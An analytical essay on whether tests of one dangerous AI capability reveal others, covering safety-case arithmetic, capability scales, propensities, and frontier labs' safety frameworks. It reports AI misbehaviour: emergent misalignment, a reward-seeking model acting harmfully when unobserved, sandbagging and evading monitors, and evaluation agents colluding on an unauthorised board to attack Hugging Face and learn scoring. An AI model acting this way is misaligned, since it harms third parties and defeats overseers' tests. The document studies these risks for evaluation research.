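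Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. For a model with an average hacking score to have a 0.1% chance of being a dangerous manipulator, the correlation between the two abilities would have to be about 0.95. That standard may be too strict, since most models that could manipulate people wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

But manipulation is only one of the untested dangers. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, point out that a full argument for safety must also claim that the list of risks is complete and that individually acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one. If a model has an independent 7% chance of being dangerous in each of four untested domains, it has about a 25% chance of being dangerous in at least one.

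### Harms that need several skills

Some harms may require technical, strategic and social skill together. To take over a company's network and keep control of it, for example, a model might have to find a flaw, plan around the defenders and talk employees into helping. Suppose that for each skill, 16% of models reach a dangerous level. If the skills are independent, the chance that a model reaches that level in all three is 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16, or 0.4%. If the skills are one ability, the same models reach it in all three, so the chance is 16%, about 40 times as high. If each pair of skills has a correlation of 0.73, the chance is about 6%.

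How strongly the skills are correlated matters most when a model has already scored high in one domain. Among models above the technical threshold, about 2.5% would also be above the other two thresholds if the skills were independent, 39% if their correlation were 0.73, and 100% if they were one ability.

When a harm requires several skills, it can be easier to show that a model is unable to cause it. If an attack on a company requires social skill, for example, a model that can't persuade anyone can't carry it out, however good it is at hacking. Evaluators need to show only that the model lacks one necessary skill, and they don't need to know whether that skill correlates with the others.

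Google DeepMind used an argument like this for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, saying that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert, and that Gemini did not have enough of both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes that such harm requires stealth. Ordinary checks can fail to stop a harmful change to an important system. For example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

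These accidents show that one quick change can do enormous damage before anyone reacts. A model that could make such a change might not need to hide for long, but accidents don't show that a scheming model could succeed without stealth.

A model would also need only one of the two skills if an accomplice supplied the other. For example, a criminal could talk to the hospital receptionist by phone.

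### Why an old correlation may fail for a new model

These calculations assume that a new model resembles the models that produced the correlation. Suppose a model would have scored 1.5 standard deviations above average in both hacking and manipulation, but its developer filters out training data about hacking. Its hacking score drops to average, while its manipulation score doesn't change. Based on the hacking score, the old correlation of 0.73 would give this model a 7% chance of being over the manipulation line, even though it is well over. Filtering doesn't always have such a large effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, kept most of its hacking skill.

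Extra training in persuasion could cause the same error by raising only the manipulation score. Regulation could make the problem worse. If a low hacking score were enough to get a model approved, developers would have a reason to lower that score in particular, which would make it a worse guide to the model's other capabilities.

The correlation also can't be used to predict how close next year's models will be to the danger line. If every model's manipulation score rises by one standard deviation, the average score will reach the current line. A model whose hacking score is average for its generation would then have a 50% chance of being over the line, whatever the correlation.

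The ADeLe Team, which develops a method for measuring AI capabilities, explains why this problem is worse for AI than for people. Factor analysis works well on human test scores partly because the structure of human abilities is stable, while developers keep creating new kinds of model. Factor analysis also can't find an ability that every current model has, or that none has, because that ability doesn't explain differences between them. For example, if every model in a sample could follow a long conversation, no factor would represent that ability, and evaluators might not realise how much their predictions depended on it.

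Tools change the comparison too. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives the example of a program that keeps track of things in the background, which effectively gives a model object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. A profile of the model alone therefore doesn't describe the model with its tools. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats the language model and its scaffold, the software that lets it take actions, as separate factors when predicting which coding tasks an AI agent will complete. An evaluator would similarly need to know which tools a model had during a hacking test and which it will have afterwards.

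### Predicting performance from a task's demands

A different approach is to work out which abilities a new task requires and check whether the model has them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, called ADeLe. Its 18 scales run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

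A language model rated 16,108 questions on every scale. A question about a girl who doesn't know that someone has moved her marble might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on each scale is the level of difficulty at which it answers half the questions correctly.

Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in logic and 2 in understanding other minds. It will probably fail a question that requires 1 in logic and 4 in understanding other minds, and the profile shows that its weaker understanding of other minds is the reason. To make more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on the ratings and the model's past results. They measured its accuracy by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing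 would score 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Score |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 |

Predictions for unfamiliar tasks were almost as good as for familiar ones, and better than those of a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions, which scored 0.79. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the method still did much better than chance but ranked about one pair in four in the wrong order. The drop was largest for reasoning models, which are the most similar to current frontier models.

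ADeLe is good evidence that evaluators can predict performance on some tasks they haven't tested, but they still have to test the abilities those tasks require. A hacking test with no questions about people can't produce a score for understanding other minds, so ADeLe would have no basis for predicting how well a model can manipulate people.

The existing questions are also weak in this area. Only about 300 could measure how well models understand other minds, and few required a model to interact with anyone. No scale covers persuasion or planning against an opponent. Reasoning models did better than others on the questions about other minds, which is a more favourable result than most theory-of-mind tests have given. Zhou and colleagues advise caution because there were so few of these questions. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the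 first version in March 2025.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability score doesn't show whether a model will use the capability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) measured propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, separately from capabilities in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. More of a capability normally helps, but too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, so only a moderately cautious model makes the best choice.

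Their formula therefore gives a high chance of success only when a propensity falls within a certain range. The researchers pushed models towards or away from traits such as caution and found that the measured traits predicted behaviour on new tasks. Capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either alone.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a model with excellent communication skills may fail at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate. This is another problem for inability arguments, because an evaluator could mistake the model's reluctance for inability, and someone could later train the reluctance away.

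### Emergent misalignment

Propensities can also spread between domains in ways that skills don't. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when asked about unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They note that the rate in the original study was 20% on eight questions picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

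Training on bad advice can have the same effect as training on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

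Wang and colleagues then looked for directions in the model's activations that had become stronger during training. One direction seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar directions in four open models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training changed a model's activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated ones.

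A disposition might spread further than a skill because a model already learns in pretraining to write in the voice of many characters, including malicious ones. Training on bad car advice may make a malicious character more likely to appear, and that character can answer almost any question. The model doesn't need new knowledge for this, whereas a model that becomes good at hacking still has to learn how to persuade people. The change can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to eliminate the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

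Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the average change was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B. In six of the eight models, including Llama, average scores for knowledge, mathematics and following instructions changed by less than two percentage points. So behaviour can change a lot while capability stays nearly the same. Ministral lost almost seven points, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes rather than misbehaviour.

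Many models do not show the effect consistently. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, perhaps because the training method altered less of its unusual architecture. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment from insecure code in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found emergent misalignment in much smaller models, but most of their datasets were not about code, and insecure code had a fairly weak effect in their experiments too. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment appeared late in training. Stopping early usually prevented it, and by then the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task.

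Some results may depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on differences in answer length. When the answers were similar in length, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

Misalignment can spread unevenly across kinds of bad behaviour. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of bad behaviour, most often deception. Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions but still increased discrimination. A short test of a model's character can therefore miss a change, just as a hacking test can miss skill at manipulation.

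A disposition may also appear only in certain situations. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a model that had learned to cheat in training went on to take seriously harmful actions when these could earn it a better score, but it seemed well behaved in tests with no obvious grader. Anthropic reports that its pre-release checks failed to reveal how reckless one of its models could be, and says that nobody yet knows how to build tests that represent how a model behaves in use. An evaluator who catches a model cheating on coding tasks therefore has good reason to look for dishonesty elsewhere, but a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another.

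## How AI developers' safety tests handle general ability

The largest AI developers mostly look for dangerous capabilities one domain at a time. Each publishes a safety framework that lists these capabilities and the precautions each one requires. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, matched each capability level with safeguards, and the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time. Frameworks of this kind have since served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

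Anthropic weakened the promise in February 2026, when it separated what it will do itself from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to those measures alone. It still uses capability thresholds to decide when a model needs more protection.

### What counts as dangerous

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third threshold covers AI systems with access to sensitive assets and enough independence and cunning to carry out serious sabotage. The fourth covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, though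 Anthropic currently applies it only to research on AI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising this framework, but OpenAI still used the framework's thresholds in September to classify a new model, Astra. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has thresholds for several kinds of weapon, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation. It also includes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

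| Capability | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Hacking | Tested, no threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tested, no threshold | Outside the framework | Threshold |
| Deception and situational awareness | Part of the sabotage threshold | Under study | Part of the approach to loss of control |

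The gap for hacking in Anthropic's column is surprising, because hacking was the main reason the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, a report on its abilities and risks, says the framework did not require this decision. So a developer can respond to a danger that its framework doesn't list, but it doesn't have to, and if it doesn't, outsiders can't point to a broken rule.

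### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's first framework had a threshold for persuasion. The most serious level, "Critical", described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the category, saying that the risks of persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

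OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework divided experts, according to Fortune (2025). Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to new threats, such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, found the argument for dropping persuasion from the framework unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking them.

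OpenAI's reason is fairly good for persuasion on its own. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI shifted people's agreement with a policy by 13 or 14 points out of 100, which is a large effect but far from convincing almost anyone of anything. OpenAI's reason is weaker for harms that combine several skills. Talking an engineer into revealing a password is a form of hacking, and it requires persuading only one person. A developer could cover this case by including people to deceive in its hacking tests, without setting a separate threshold for persuasion.

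Without the category, OpenAI's hacking tests can warn of manipulation only to the extent that the two skills are related.

Anthropic measures some of these skills, but its framework sets no threshold for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. Using such a version is sensible because it makes a low score less likely to reflect only the model's unwillingness. But a simulated campaign can't show whether real people would change their minds.

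### Deception as a problem for every test

In its framework, Anthropic treats deception as part of the threat of sabotage rather than as a skill with its own threshold. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic reasons that a model can cause this kind of harm only if it tries to and succeeds. It therefore assesses the model's propensities separately from the monitoring and security that might stop the model. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low, though higher than for earlier models.

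Skill at deception affects both halves of this argument, because a deceptive model might behave well while people are watching and might also evade monitoring. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was not deceptive enough to invalidate the company's evidence. If a later model were, the problem would extend beyond sabotage to tests of biology and hacking, because the model could have faked a low score.

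OpenAI studies a related ability, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its best. A model needs some situational awareness to do this well, because it must recognise that it is being tested and guess what the testers hope to see. Sandbagging is one of several "research categories" for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests. OpenAI formally tracks a category, as it does biology, hacking and self-improvement, only after the category meets its criteria.

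### Looking for a jump in general ability

Anthropic takes general ability into account mainly through its threshold for AI research. The company will consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is twice as fast as expected and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. To measure the speed of progress, Anthropic needs a single number for how capable each model is.

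It uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Anthropic looks only at those of its models that set a new record on the index. It fits one straight line to the earlier records and another to the later ones, then calculates

slope ratio = later rate of improvement / earlier rate of improvement

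If the index rose by 10 points a year and then by 20, for example, the ratio would be 2. Anthropic tried starting the later period at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, so progress had sped up, but how much depended on the starting model.

Part of the uncertainty came from a shortage of hard benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and a benchmark says little about a model that gets nearly everything right. Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and another has a difficulty of 4. Using Epoch AI's formula with α = 1, three models would get these scores:

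| Model's capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

If luck adds one percentage point to the middle model's score, its estimated capability rises from 4 to about 4.8 on the easy benchmark, but only to 4.04 on the hard one. A developer with mostly easy benchmarks can therefore tell that a new model is very capable, but not how much more capable it is than the previous one.

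The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic recalculated it 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got a wide range of results for Mythos Preview. The company warns that a different reasonable selection could emphasise the model's strengths or hide them. This is to be expected if abilities are partly separate, because a model that is unusually good at code will score higher when more of the benchmarks test coding.

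A jump in the index also doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic interviewed the people who made the advances and concluded that AI hadn't helped them much, but it kept the details secret. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that much help, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

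In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic should have declared the research threshold crossed by November. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly three. Before making that estimate, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and found a substantial improvement on tasks with answers that are easy to check, but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. These findings are compatible, since AI could double the speed of research while people still do the parts it does badly.

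Those parts seem to involve judgement more than technical skill. On Anthropic's AI research tasks, Mythos Preview reached every threshold meant to represent four or eight hours of expert work. In a survey of 18 staff, its reported weaknesses included managing vague week-long projects, understanding the organisation's priorities, and checking its own work. Only one of the 18 thought it could already replace a junior researcher or engineer. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on the impressions of people who used the model, which it admits are subjective.

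### Agents that cooperated during a hacking test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking evaluation behaved in a way that it was not designed to measure. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

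Breaking into the platform took technical skill, which the evaluation was meant to measure. The agents also shared information, worked towards a common goal and tried to figure out what the graders wanted. Doing this took strategic and social abilities, even though the agents were mostly dealing with each other.

A single agent's score can also understate how dangerous a group of communicating agents is. Suppose each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way into a system. An evaluator who tests a few of them separately will probably conclude that they can't break in. But with 1,200 such agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, and if the agents can communicate, the one that succeeds can tell the rest how to get in.

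The incident is strong evidence that a technical test can bring out strategic behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that training in hacking produces strategic skill, because the agents may already have learned to cooperate in pretraining. It also does not show that the agents could manipulate people, since agents that share a goal are easy for each other to persuade.

Propensity also matters here. About 500 of the agents on the message board didn't join the attack, though they may have been just as able to. To separate propensity from ability, evaluators could run the same agents alone and in groups, with and without a way to communicate, and record both what they attempt and what they achieve. A hacking score covers only the achievements that the evaluators expected.

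### What biology tests have shown

Developers' most direct tests of whether AI helps people do something dangerous have been in biology. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks.

This result is a reason not to rely on written tests, even within one domain. A model may know every step of a procedure, but a beginner using it still has to handle the equipment and notice when something looks wrong. So a model that scores well on questions about laboratory work may not be able to help a beginner complete it.

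The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, however. Suppose 8 of 76 novices had finished without AI and 15 of 77 with it. The success rate would have nearly doubled, but a difference that large could still arise by chance about one time in eight. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026.

Anthropic's tests for new biological weapons focus on experts rather than beginners. In its November tests of Mythos 5.2, teams used the model on demanding scientific projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for results produced with Opus 5.5. Across two groups of 16 participants, 27 people said they couldn't have finished within the allowed 16 hours without the model.

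No team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing research and analysing data, but often cited barely relevant work and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but was "not convinced that this methodology" would show in advance when a model was about to cross it.

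The view that skills share general parts supports this doubt. As in the earlier example of negotiating a contract, one very weak subskill can hide improvement in all the others. If each new model gets better at everything a project needs except judging which ideas are feasible, results will improve only modestly. A later model with good judgement could then succeed far more often, and an evaluator who tracked only the overall result would have had little warning. Testing judgement separately would help, but only if evaluators had correctly identified it as the weak point.

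Anthropic has also changed what the threshold means. In April 2026, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" capable groups develop weapons far deadlier than those of the past. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make scientists more productive in general. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could give well-resourced groups significant help, but judged that the model fell short of the threshold. Under the July policy, the test is instead whether a model can stand in for scarce human experts.

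The new wording describes the danger better, since search engines help scientists too. But a company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it needs to explain the change clearly, or outsiders can't tell whether it has corrected a mistake or avoided an obligation. Outsiders also have little to check. In an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR pointed out how much the decision depended on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for this threshold dated from May.

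### Safety scores that follow general ability

A score can also look like evidence about safety when it mostly measures general ability. For example, if a benchmark for honesty asks models about common misconceptions, a model that knows more facts will score higher even if it is no more honest.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to check whether a safety benchmark mostly measures general capability. They took the first principal component of models' scores on ordinary benchmarks as a measure of general capability, and calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many of the correlations were high, so a developer could improve its scores on those benchmarks just by building a more capable model, and then present the result as progress in safety.

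A safety benchmark may still be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with general capability. More capable models might really be safer in some respects, such as understanding which requests are harmful. If the correlation is 0.9, general capability predicts 81% of the variance in the safety scores, and the other 19% may contain useful information. Evaluators can test this by comparing models with equal general ability and seeing whether the benchmark predicts how they behave in use. A July 2026 audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents had mixed results, so evaluators need to check each benchmark separately.

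A strong correlation with general ability is less of a flaw in tests of dangerous capabilities, because these tests are supposed to measure ability. But it limits how much they add to a general index. If a hacking test ranked every model exactly as the index does, the index would be enough. The test is most useful for models whose hacking ability differs from what the index would predict, such as one whose developer has removed security data from its training.

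### Why developers still test by domain

The best argument for domain tests is that a developer can use the results to decide what to do next. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for hacking and biology, so the company can offer it to everyone. Organisations that do legitimate work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. With only a general capability score of 160, Anthropic could not have known which requests to block, so it could only have restricted the whole model or none of it.

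Domain tests also connect a result to a particular harm, which makes it easier to set rules in advance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model met the Critical threshold for hacking because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model to which OpenAI had given that rating, which required stronger safeguards. Engineers can test for this ability and design protections against it, but it is hard to say what protections a model needs if they know only that it is "generally intelligent".

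The main objection is that developers can write thresholds only for dangers they have already thought of. Blocking dangerous biology questions protects against users who ask them, but not against a model that acts on its own in an unexpected way, as the agents did in July. The more general a model's abilities are, the more it can do that no threshold covers.

General measures are more useful for this second kind of danger because they can prompt a search before anyone knows what to look for. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview when early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. The company spent 24 hours checking an early version's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. This check, the company's first of its kind, did not require a result in biology or hacking to cross a threshold.
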